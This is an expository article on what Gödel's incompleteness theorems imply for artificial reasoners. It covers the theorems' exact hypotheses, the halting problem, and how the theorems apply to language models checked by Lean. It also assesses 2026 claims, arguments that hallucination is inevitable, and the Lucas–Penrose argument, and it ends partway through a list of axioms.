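# What Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply for artificial reasoners

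## What Gödel proved and under which conditions

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of formal proof. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published both in 1931, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*. The first theorem states that for any consistent system of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic, there are arithmetical statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. The second states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. A computer that reasons by fixed rules closely resembles a formal system, so people have argued from these theorems that machines can never equal human mathematicians, that they cannot improve themselves or trust the programs they build, and that nobody can check them for safety. The strength of these arguments depends largely on the theorems' exact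 conditions, which popular accounts tend to omit.

The theorems came as a shock to the German mathematician David Hilbert and his school, who in the 1920s hoped to write mathematics out as formal systems and then prove, by elementary means, that these systems never produce a contradiction. Gödel was trying to help with this project. According to the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, he set out in 1930 to prove the consistency of analysis using only arithmetic, but ran into paradoxes about truth, which led him to incompleteness. He announced the first theorem in a casual remark at a conference in Königsberg that September. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, worked out the second theorem independently and wrote to Gödel about it in November, but Gödel had already sent off a paper that contained it.

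### Formal systems

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements, such that a program can check any proposed proof. Logicians often write T for an arbitrary theory and call the statements provable in T its theorems. For example, a simple theory might have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, "from 'n is even', derive 'n + 2 is even'". The sequence "0 is even, 2 is even, 4 is even" is then a proof of its last line. A program can check this proof by comparing each line with the axiom and the rule, without understanding evenness.

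This toy theory is sound, which means that it proves only true statements. Adding the axiom "1 is even" makes it unsound, because it can then prove that 7 is even. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The extended theory is still consistent, since it cannot prove any statement of the form "n is not even". Consistency is therefore weaker than soundness. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove false statements as long as it does not also prove their negations.

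A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. The original toy, with "n is not even" admitted to its language, is incomplete, because it neither proves nor refutes "3 is even". That gap is easy to fill with one more axiom, "1 is not even", and a matching rule. The gaps that Gödel found are of a sort that no such repair closes. (Logicians also use "complete" in another sense. The main result of Gödel's dissertation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* records, was a completeness theorem for first-order logic. It establishes that the rules of logic suffice to derive whatever follows from given axioms, and it leaves open whether the axioms settle every question.)

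The two theories that matter most are Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). PA is the standard theory of the whole numbers. Its basic axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors, and they specify how addition and multiplication work. PA also has induction axioms, which state that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property that a formula can express, so there are infinitely many, but a program can easily recognise them. Replacing induction with one small axiom gives a very weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. ZF is about sets rather than numbers, but mathematicians can define the numbers as particular sets inside it, and its axioms are enough for most of mathematics.

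In computability theory, a set is decidable if a program can determine in finite time whether any given item belongs to it. A set is computably enumerable if a program that may run forever can list its members. The theorems of any formal system are computably enumerable because a program can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each one is a proof, and print the last line of those that are. Every theorem eventually appears in this list, but at no point does the list reveal that a missing statement will never appear. If both a set and its complement are computably enumerable, the set is decidable, because a program can run the two listings side by side until the item appears in one of them.

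### The halting problem

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer that still serves as the standard definition of a program. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each state of the machine and each symbol under the head, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it enters a designated state. Nobody has found a mechanical procedure that a Turing machine cannot imitate, and the claim that none exists is called the Church–Turing thesis. Gödel wrote his paper before this work and proved his theorems for one comprehensive system and its extensions. Logicians could extend them to every formal system only once they had an exact definition of "mechanical".

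The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. The answer is obvious for many programs, but for others it depends on an unsolved mathematical problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not such a sum runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. A general method for the halting problem would therefore settle this conjecture, and many others, without any mathematical insight.

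No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose there were such a tester, H, which always finishes and is always correct. We could then use H to build a program, D, that takes the text of any program P and runs H to test whether P halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct. Textbooks routinely credit this theorem to Turing's original paper, but in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins (2024) questioned that attribution.

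The programs that halt are still computably enumerable. One can run all programs in rotation, a few more steps in each round, and list every program that stops. No program can list those that run forever, since the two listings together would solve the halting problem.

### From halting to the first theorem

No formal system T that can express statements of the form "program P halts on input x" is both sound and complete, because such a system would let a program solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Given P and x, the program could go through all strings in order until it found a proof in T of either "P halts on x" or "P does not halt on x". The search would end because T is complete, and the proved statement would be true because T is sound. *Foundations* (2020) gives the step from completeness to decidability in much this form, and *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*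 (2023) classes the argument among "the computer scientist's proofs" and recommends it for an elementary course.

If a program halts, even a weak theory can prove that it does, because the proof can simply list the steps of the computation. So any statement about whether a program halts that T leaves undecided concerns a program that never halts. For every sound T, there is a program that runs forever but that T does not prove runs forever.

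The proof by search requires only that all of T's theorems of the form "P halts" be true. Logicians call a theory with this property 1-consistent, or Σ₁-sound. Consistency alone ensures that theorems of the form "P never halts" are true, because if P did halt, T would prove that too and contradict itself. But a consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever, and nothing will ever expose the mistake. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019) compares such a theorem to a false promise. T proves that P halts eventually, but for any particular number of steps, it also proves that P has not halted by then. No finite selection of these theorems yields a contradiction.

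### Gödel's own sentence

Gödel instead constructed an explicit undecided sentence. He began by turning formulas into numbers. He gave each basic symbol of his system an odd number: 1 for "0", 3 for "f" (meaning "the successor of"), 5 for "not", and so on. A string of symbols with the codes n₁, n₂, n₃ … then has the number 2^n₁ × 3^n₂ × 5^n₃ …, with the primes in order as bases. For example, the numeral for two, "ff0", has the codes 3, 3 and 1, so its number is 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1080. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so anyone can recover the string from its number. Proofs are sequences of formulas, and they get numbers in the same way.

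Statements about proofs now become statements about numbers. Gödel defined "x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y" through a chain of 45 definitions that starts from divisibility, and a program can check each of these by a limited search. The 46th definition, "provable", puts no limit on the search, because a formula counts as provable if it has a proof with any number, however large. Gödel also showed that addition, multiplication and the logical words are enough to express such notions. In modern notation, □φ is the arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when T proves φ. If T does prove φ, it also proves □φ, since the proof can be verified by a calculation in T.

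What remains is to make a sentence refer to its own number. The diagonal lemma does this for any property at all. Let A(x) be a formula with one blank, x. Then a program can construct a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(number of D),

where the double arrow means that both sides are true or both are false. The construction runs as follows.

1. Let diag(n) be the number of the sentence that results from taking the formula with number n and putting the numeral for n into its blank. A program can compute diag, so T can express it.
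2. Let B(x) be the formula A(diag(x)), and let b be its number.
3. Let D be B(b), which is B with the numeral for its own number in the blank.

D is equivalent to A(diag(b)). Here diag(b) is the number of the sentence obtained by putting b into formula number b. That sentence is B(b), which is D itself.

Applying the lemma to the property "is not provable in T" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G (¬ means "not"). People often read G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution, because the lemma guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. Gödel saw nothing circular in G, because it is about a definite formula that an arithmetical rule picks out, and that formula only afterwards turns out to be G itself.

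Suppose that T proves G. Then T also proves □G, because any proof in T can be verified within T. But T proves ¬□G as well, by the equivalence of G and ¬□G, so T is inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G, G is true.

Now suppose that T proves ¬G. Then T proves □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. But if T is consistent, no number does, and T proves this separately for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gödel called a theory ω-consistent if it never proves that a number with some property exists while also proving, for each number, that it lacks the property. He made ω-consistency a hypothesis of his theorem, and it is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, adding ¬G as an axiom to a consistent T gives a theory that is consistent but not ω-consistent. It has the same defect as in the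 case of the program that "halts" at no particular step.

J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra hypothesis in 1936. In place of "there is a proof of φ" he used "there is a proof of φ, and no proof of not-φ has a smaller number". The trick is easier to follow with programs, as *Incompleteness Ex Machina* presents it. Let R be a program that takes the text of a program P and searches through all strings for proofs in T. If it finds a proof that P never halts on its own text, R halts. If it finds a proof that P does halt on its own text, R enters an endless loop. Run R on itself, and assume that T is consistent:

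- If T proved "R never halts on its own text", the search would find that proof and R would halt. T could then write out this finite computation and prove that R halts, which contradicts the assumption.
- If T proved "R halts on its own text", the search would find that proof and R would loop. T could follow R into the loop and prove that it never halts, and the contradiction is the same.

So T proves neither statement, and plain consistency was enough. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem under three hypotheses: the axioms of T have a definition that a program can check, T is consistent, and T includes a fragment of PA with restricted induction. The third hypothesis is specific to that proof, since Q suffices for Rosser's theorem.

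### The second theorem

Con(T) is the arithmetical statement that T is consistent. One can write it as ¬□(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1. The second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove Con(T).

The idea is that the argument "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G" is itself a piece of elementary mathematics, which T can carry out. T thus proves Con(T) → ¬□G, and therefore Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and a consistent T does not. Gödel only sketched this in his paper and announced a sequel with the details, which never appeared. Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays published the first full proof in 1939. Modern proofs rest on three conditions, due in this form to the logician Martin Löb:

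- if T proves φ, then T proves □φ;
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ);
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

From G → ¬□G, the first two conditions give □G → □¬□G. The third gives □G → □□G. If T proves both □G and its negation, T proves 0 = 1, so T can establish □G → □(0 = 1), and turning this round yields Con(T) → ¬□G. (The second theorem also follows directly from Löb's theorem, a result of 1955 about statements of the form □φ → φ.)

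The conditions are needed because the second theorem depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic. Rosser's substitute for □ picks out the same theorems when T is consistent. Yet T can prove the "consistency" statement built from it, and that proof does not show that T is consistent. T has a short proof of 0 ≠ 1, coded by some number k, and can verify that no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1. A proof of 0 = 1 with a larger number would not count under Rosser's definition, because the proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller number.

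### What each hypothesis does

The theorems require T to be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. If T proves both A and not-A, it can derive "A or B" from A, for any B, and then derive B from "A or B" and not-A. Such a theory is complete but useless, and it proves both its own consistency and its own inconsistency.

The theorems also require that a program can check the axioms, a condition that is easier to overlook. Let true arithmetic be the theory whose axioms are all the true statements about whole numbers in the language of addition and multiplication. It is sound, it contains PA, and it is complete, since every such statement or its negation is true. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorems, because no program can list the axioms of true arithmetic, so it is not a formal system. A program that listed them would list every true statement of the form "P never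 halts", and so could be used to solve the halting problem. However cleverly the axioms are chosen, if a program can check them and the theory is consistent and contains PA, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in it.

The theory must also contain enough arithmetic, and some interesting theories do not. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication is complete, and that a program can decide every statement in it. Thoralf Skolem showed the same for multiplication without addition. Gödel's construction needs both operations because it has to encode long sequences, such as the lines of a proof or the steps of a calculation, as single numbers and decode them again. Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete and decidable, and so is elementary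 Euclidean geometry. Although the reals include the whole numbers, no formula in the theory's language singles them out, so the theory cannot encode proofs as Gödel's construction requires.

Q contains enough arithmetic for the first theorem. The standard proofs of the second need somewhat more, roughly Q plus a limited form of induction, together with a provability formula that satisfies conditions like those above. A theory about other objects, such as ZF, is also incomplete if one can define the numbers inside it and derive the axioms of Q for them, and so are all its consistent formal extensions. The theorems also hold for intuitionistic systems, which do without the classical principle that every statement is true or false.

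### Two misstatements

Gödel showed that each suitable formal system fails to prove some truth, and that this truth varies with the system. He did not find truths that nobody can prove, as popular accounts often report. No truth is unprovable in every system, for the trivial reason that any statement A has a one-line proof in the theory that takes A as an axiom. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a new theory that proves G but has an undecided sentence of its own. Stronger theories can also prove what weaker ones cannot in less trivial ways. Gödel noted in 1931 that his undecided sentences become decidable once one adds higher types of sets to the system. Goodstein's theorem, a natural example, states that certain sequences of whole numbers grow enormously at first but all eventually reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff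 Paris showed that PA cannot prove it.

A more careful version of the claim holds. If ZF is consistent, there are arithmetical truths it cannot prove, and ZF covers the methods that mathematicians ordinarily accept. Proving those truths would take new axioms, which people might reasonably disagree about accepting. This is a limit on present methods and does not show that any truth is absolutely unprovable.

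The second theorem gives no reason to doubt arithmetic, although it is often said to, on the grounds that arithmetic "cannot even prove its own consistency". Torkel Franzén's book *Gödel's theorem* (2005) discusses what the incompleteness theorems do and do not establish, and includes a chapter entitled "Skepticism and confidence". If PA did prove Con(PA), the proof would not be evidence that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Somebody who suspects that PA is inconsistent has no reason to trust what it proves about itself. The absence of such a proof is therefore no evidence against PA.

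Gödel's second theorem still allows PA's consistency to be proved using principles that PA itself cannot prove. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof, using a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers up to the infinite ordinal ε₀. This principle is in some respects quite modest, and even many mathematicians who are wary of full set theory accept it. ZF also proves Con(PA), in a few lines, by defining the set of whole numbers and checking that the axioms of PA hold there. How much such a proof should reassure someone who doubts PA's consistency depends on whether they find its assumptions safer than PA's.

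## When the theorems apply to a machine that reasons

Gödel's theorems are about sets of statements, so anyone applying them to a machine must first decide which statements count as the machine's own. The usual choice is its assertions, meaning every answer it would output if asked every possible question.

The set of sentences a machine asserts is different from the program that produces it, though people often confuse the two. Every program follows its rules exactly, and PA can describe each of its steps, so the workings of any computer are as orderly as a formal system. But this is also true of a program that prints every string of symbols in turn, and that program asserts every sentence along with its negation. Turing drew the distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Errors of functioning are mechanical or electrical faults. Errors of conclusion are false outputs,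 which a machine can produce without any such fault, but only once somebody attaches a meaning to what it prints.

Some theorems do concern programs as such, whatever they assert. Examples are the undecidability of the halting problem and Rice's theorem, which rules out general methods for determining what programs compute. The incompleteness theorems concern the assertions, and they apply under four conditions:

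- A program can list the assertions. Any machine that a Turing machine can imitate meets this condition, neural networks included, because one can run a copy of it on every question in turn. The condition can fail if the machine takes assertions back.
- The assertions are closed under logic, which means that the machine also asserts whatever follows from them.
- They are consistent.
- They include enough arithmetic: the axioms of Q for the first theorem, and some induction as well for the second.

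The theorems can apply even if the machine's assertions aren't closed under deduction, because we can add everything that follows from them. If the enlarged set is consistent and includes Q, it leaves out both some sentence and that sentence's negation. The machine asserts only part of the enlarged set, so it doesn't settle that sentence either. This works only if the machine never contradicts itself, since one contradiction, on any subject, would bring every sentence into the enlarged set.

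### A language model with and without a proof checker

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Its raw assertions contain many errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more. The best system tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, gave incorrect information in about 30% of cases. Language models also give conflicting answers when the same question is reworded, so a model might assert the Gödel sentence of PA in response to one wording and deny it in response to another. They also often accept premises while rejecting what follows from them. The incompleteness theorems therefore don't apply directly to a model's raw assertions.

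Suppose we keep only the statements that the model proves in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant in which users write proofs in a formal language and a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Every statement we keep is therefore a theorem of Lean's formal system, which includes PA and much more. If that system is consistent, there is a sentence R that Lean can neither prove nor disprove, so we will never keep R or its negation.

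This limit comes from Lean's axioms and rules, so a mathematician who submits proofs to the same kernel will never get R or its negation accepted either. The mathematician or the model could add R as a new axiom, which Lean allows, but as with G, this would leave another sentence undecided. In practice, neither is likely to run into R. Proof attempts usually fail because nobody has found the proof or because the statement is false.

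### Reasoners that revise their beliefs

People and machines can both retract what they have asserted. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in 1947, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible. In 1950 he gave a similar answer to the objection that Gödel's results place human minds above machines, pointing out that people often give wrong answers too. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose later developed this objection.

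If a machine can revise its assertions, the set of statements that matters is its considered view, which consists of what it asserts and never takes back. A program can list everything the machine ever asserts, but the machine's behaviour up to any given point doesn't guarantee that an assertion is final. The philosopher Hilary Putnam studied this situation in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965). A property is a trial-and-error predicate if some program, given any item, produces an endless series of yes-or-no answers that changes only finitely many times and settles on the correct answer.

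The halting problem, which no program can solve outright, is solvable in this sense. A machine can simulate a program P, answering "runs forever" at first and switching to "halts" if P stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but a user who sees "runs forever" can never be sure it won't change later.

Robert Jeroslow extended the idea to whole theories in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories* (1975). An experimental logic is a system whose axioms and rules may change over time, and its theorems are the statements that it eventually accepts for good. For example, a program can go through all arithmetical sentences in order, accepting each one unless it contradicts PA together with the sentences already accepted, and accepting its negation otherwise. The program cannot test for contradictions in advance, so it proceeds as if there were none and revises its choices when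 it finds one. Its choice about each sentence changes only finitely often. If PA is consistent, the program settles on a theory that includes PA and is both consistent and complete, which Gödel's theorems rule out for ordinary systems.

A program that revises its axioms can also avoid the second theorem, using a method that goes back to Solomon Feferman's work in 1960. Suppose the program accepts the axioms of PA one by one while it searches for contradictions. If it finds one that follows from the first n axioms, it drops axiom n and all later ones. PA can prove that the axioms this program keeps for good are consistent, since any contradiction among them would eventually have turned up, and the program would have dropped one of the axioms involved. If PA is consistent, the program keeps every axiom, so the list it settles on is PA itself. But PA cannot prove that the program keeps them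 all, so the proof should not reassure anyone who doubts PA.

However much a program revises its assertions, it cannot settle on all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. Arithmetic can express the property "the program eventually asserts x for good", so the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D that is true exactly when the program does not settle on D. The program therefore either settles on D, which is then false, or never settles on D, which is then true. It follows that the complete theory above must contain false statements. This argument is essentially Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. It requires neither consistency nor closure, so it applies even to the raw assertions of a language model, but it shows only that they are not both free of error and exhaustive, which is unsurprising.

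### Three claims from 2026

An editorial in The Indian Express cited Gödel's theorems as a possible limit on superintelligent AI. It granted that language models rest on probability and statistics instead of formal logic, but argued that probability and statistics are formal systems too. Probability theory does have axioms, and engineers use it to build language models, but a model's outputs are not theorems of probability theory. Gödel's theorems also don't apply to every formal system. Tarski's theory of the real numbers, for example, is complete.

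In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) represents the "reasoning component" of a generative model as a formal theory. He assumes that a program can recognise the theory's axioms, that the theory is consistent, and that it includes enough arithmetic. Under these conditions, some sentence is undecided in the theory. He does not show that any actual generative model has a component that meets them.

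His argument also has a gap. He infers that the system as a whole cannot settle that sentence because its theory does not decide it, and the sentences its theory decides are a subset of the tasks the system solves. This is like inferring that 3 is not a whole number because it is not even. The system might answer correctly by some route other than a proof in its theory. The paper's other main result, that the gains from expanding a model must shrink towards zero, does not depend on Gödel's theorems. It follows from assuming that each new system solves every task the last one did and measuring performance as a share of a fixed pool of tasks, since that share can never fall or exceed 100%. The gains could still be large for a long time, and the final share could still be 100%.

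In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, the independent researcher Buono (2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that every "finite syntactic system" fails to produce at least one theorem about its own limits. He counts AI systems, legal systems and set theory as such systems. His main theorem requires a system to be consistent and expressive enough to encode its own statements. But he then extends the conclusion to all finite systems, however expressive, arguing that a system containing a representation of itself would need infinitely many levels. Gödel's numbering shows that this argument is wrong. Set theory represents its own proofs as numbers without any such hierarchy, and it proves a theorem about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence.

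Buono concedes that language models contradict themselves across prompts and probably lack the required expressive power. He proposes two ways around this. One is to apply the theorem to a single run of a model, but a run produces one finite text, which is not closed under logical deduction. The other is to combine the model with a proof checker such as Lean's kernel. The first theorem does apply there, as explained above, but he also claims that retraining the model creates a new blind spot and that each improvement brings new ones elsewhere. This doesn't follow, because the sentence R depends only on Lean's axioms and rules, and retraining changes only which of Lean's theorems the model manages to prove.

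### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Another group of arguments uses the diagonal method without Gödel's theorems. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offered a proof that no training method can eliminate hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. They treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every input string, and the truth as a function f that assigns each input its one correct output. They define a model as hallucinating if it differs from f on at least one input at every stage of its training.

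The proof starts from any list of models that a program can produce, with each stage of each model's training as a separate entry. We also list all possible inputs, then define a function f whose value on input 0 differs from the output of entry 0, whose value on input 1 differs from the output of entry 1, and so on. This f is computable, and every entry gets at least one input wrong. If we instead make f's value on each input i differ from the outputs of all entries up to i, every entry gets infinitely many inputs wrong.

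The mathematics is correct, but f is an artificial function whose "correct" answers are chosen to differ from the outputs of the models on a list. A program that computes f makes no errors about f, but it can't be on that list. The theorem shows that no single model can learn every computable function, but it does not imply that a model must make mistakes about medicine or French history. Xu and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover models that get information about f from sources other than training examples, such as databases or symbolic reasoning tools.

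More importantly, the definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f has some other answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that any model that answers some question outside its training data will be wrong for some choice of f. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It can use a database of questions with correct answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. The same reply works against versions of the argument that use the halting problem, such as the one by Banerjee and colleagues mentioned in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). A program asked whether other programs halt need never be wrong if it sometimes answers "I don't know".

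Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation of actual hallucinations. The first stage of training fits a model to the distribution of text in its data, and they prove that a model that fits well will make errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear there exactly once, one should expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models that a benchmark will deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, for some stated threshold t. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater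 than t. With t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

There is some evidence that such incentives work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models with a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced incorrect answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This would be puzzling if hallucination were logically necessary. A trade-off does seem unavoidable, however, because a system that is never wrong must leave some questions unanswered.

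### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

In one case, machine learning researchers found a question that the standard axioms of mathematics leave open. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (2019). These axioms, called ZFC, are ZF plus the axiom of choice, which concerns selecting elements from infinitely many sets at once.

Their learner sees a fixed number of random samples from an unknown probability distribution and must output a finite set that captures most of the probability. They assume the distribution is concentrated on finitely many points, but the learner isn't told how many or which. If the points are whole numbers, the learner can simply output every number up to the largest one in the sample. After n samples, the chance that the next one is larger than all of them is at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution.

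This method fails for real numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive one. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a successful learner exists if and only if only finitely many sizes of infinity lie between those of the whole numbers and the reals. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute this condition. The continuum hypothesis, which says that no sizes lie in between, implies that a learner exists. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute that hypothesis, and the forcing method that Paul Cohen introduced in 1963 can be used to show that ZFC cannot rule out infinitely many sizes in between.

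The result is a real but narrow case of incompleteness. "Learner" here means any mathematical function from samples to finite sets, including functions that no program can compute. When a learner exists, its construction relies on orderings of the real numbers. The axiom of choice guarantees that these orderings exist, but nobody can write them down. The standard theory of learning to classify examples has no comparable gap, because a quantity called the VC dimension determines which families of classifiers are learnable. The undecidability also depends on data points with infinitely many digits. A computer stores only finitely many digits for each data point, so the possible data points can be numbered, and the method for whole numbers then works.

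## The argument that human mathematicians surpass every machine

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher Lucas gave the best-known argument that Gödel's theorems place human minds above machines. He claimed that no machine can do everything a mind can, so if he was right, building a machine with all of a human's cognitive abilities is impossible even in principle (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*). Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, mentions the argument as one reason people have given for thinking that AI systems could not design ever more capable successors, and refers readers elsewhere for replies.

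### Lucas's argument

Lucas starts from any machine that somebody claims is the equal of a human mathematician, and argues as follows.

1. Suppose that a machine M can output as true exactly the mathematical statements that a certain mathematician can.
2. M works by definite rules, so the statements it can output are the theorems of a formal system T.
3. T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, so it does not prove its Gödel sentence G. M therefore cannot output G as true.
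4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that M cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning works for any other machine, so no machine is the mathematician's equal.

Step 2 holds only for what a machine asserts, and only under the conditions in the previous section. Suppose that M meets them. Randomness would not help M, because T can include everything that any permitted series of random choices would produce. Adding G to M's axioms would not help either, because the result is a new machine with its own Gödel sentence.

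Turing had already objected that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once, since some other machine could give the right answer. Lucas replied that he doesn't need to outdo them all at once. Anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine, and Lucas claims he can find a fault in whichever one they name. This is a good reply, but it relies on step 4.

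The argument fails at step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if T is consistent. The mathematician can prove that conditional, but so can M, because the proof of the second theorem shows that T proves Con(T) → G. To assert G itself, the mathematician must also know that T is consistent. Putnam made this objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960), and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf developed it in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967).

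Mathematicians do have good reasons to think that PA is consistent, which is perhaps why step 4 sounds plausible. But a theory that captures everything a mathematician could prove might be as complicated as a brain. Even a small change to PA can make its consistency very hard to judge, as Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, illustrates with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement R that a certain program never halts. Consider the theory PA + R:

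- If R is false, the program halts, so PA proves that it halts, and PA + R is inconsistent.
- If PA + R is inconsistent, PA proves that R is false. PA is sound, so R is false.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement, R, that a certain program never halts. Peano arithmetic with R added as an axiom is consistent if and only if R is true, so anyone who could see whether it is consistent could settle the Riemann hypothesis. The same holds for any other statement that a program never halts. A mind that could judge the consistency of every theory could therefore solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. Lucas can't assume that minds have this ability without assuming his conclusion.

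Lucas was aware of the gap. He admitted that we have no absolute proof that the machine is consistent and can say only that it is consistent if we are. He then argued that people may reasonably assert their own consistency. People contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the statements when they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also thought that we have to assume we are consistent for thought to be possible at all.

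Even if this is right, the mathematician cannot infer "T is consistent" from "I am consistent" without the further premise that T captures the mathematician's own reasoning. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to believe that anyone could learn this by introspection. A brain scan might reveal it, but the scan would be new information from outside, and M could, without contradiction, use the same information to work out that T is consistent and that G is true. A defender of Lucas might say that whoever proposes M as a model of a sane mathematician is vouching for its consistency, but M may rely on that assurance if the mathematician may.

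Lucas's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because he allowed that a very complex device might one day answer Gödel's question correctly. He would say its builders had created a mind and not a machine, since nobody could work out its behaviour from its parts. This exception doesn't cover a program on a digital computer, because the program's rules determine every step no matter how complex it is.

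### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in his Gibbs lecture of 1951. He held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or it can never solve certain problems about whole-number solutions to equations. He added that both might be true. Koellner reports that Gödel, who was usually cautious in his claims, called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

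The disjunction is about an idealised mind that has unlimited time and memory and never makes mistakes. A statement is absolutely provable if such a mind could prove it, and absolutely undecidable if such a mind could prove neither it nor its negation. Suppose that the absolutely provable statements are exactly the theorems of some formal system T. An idealised mind proves only truths, so T is sound. By the first theorem, there is a true arithmetical sentence that T does not prove. T does not prove its negation either, since the negation is false. T proves everything that the idealised mind can prove, so this sentence is absolutely undecidable.

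The argument must concern an idealised mathematician, because an actual person asserts only finitely many statements in a lifetime, and a simple program could print them all from a list. Critics have questioned what the idealised claim means. In *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* (1995), Feferman endorses a caution from the logician George Boolos, who found it far from obvious what it means for a mind to be a finite machine. Boolos also noted that saying a Turing machine represents a mind does not specify how it does so.

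Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can in principle solve every mathematical problem, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He allowed that a finite rule might produce all the axioms humans find evident. In that case, he said, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is correct. If we did, we would also know the rule is consistent, which would be a mathematical insight the rule does not produce.

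Gödel also thought that each half of the disjunction counts against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If there are absolutely undecidable problems, mathematics seems not to be a human creation, because a creator would know all the properties of what they create. Both inferences need assumptions that aren't part of the proof. The first assumes that a physical brain can do nothing that a Turing machine can't, and the second assumes that people who make up rules can discover everything that follows from them.

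### Knowing that one is a machine

Logicians have since made the concept of absolute provability precise enough to prove theorems about it. Koellner works in a system called EAT, which adds principles about truth and absolute provability to PA. Write Kφ for "φ is absolutely provable", or "the idealised mind can know φ". The basic principles for K are:

- Kφ holds for every logical truth φ.
- If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ.
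- If Kφ, then φ.
- If Kφ, then KKφ.

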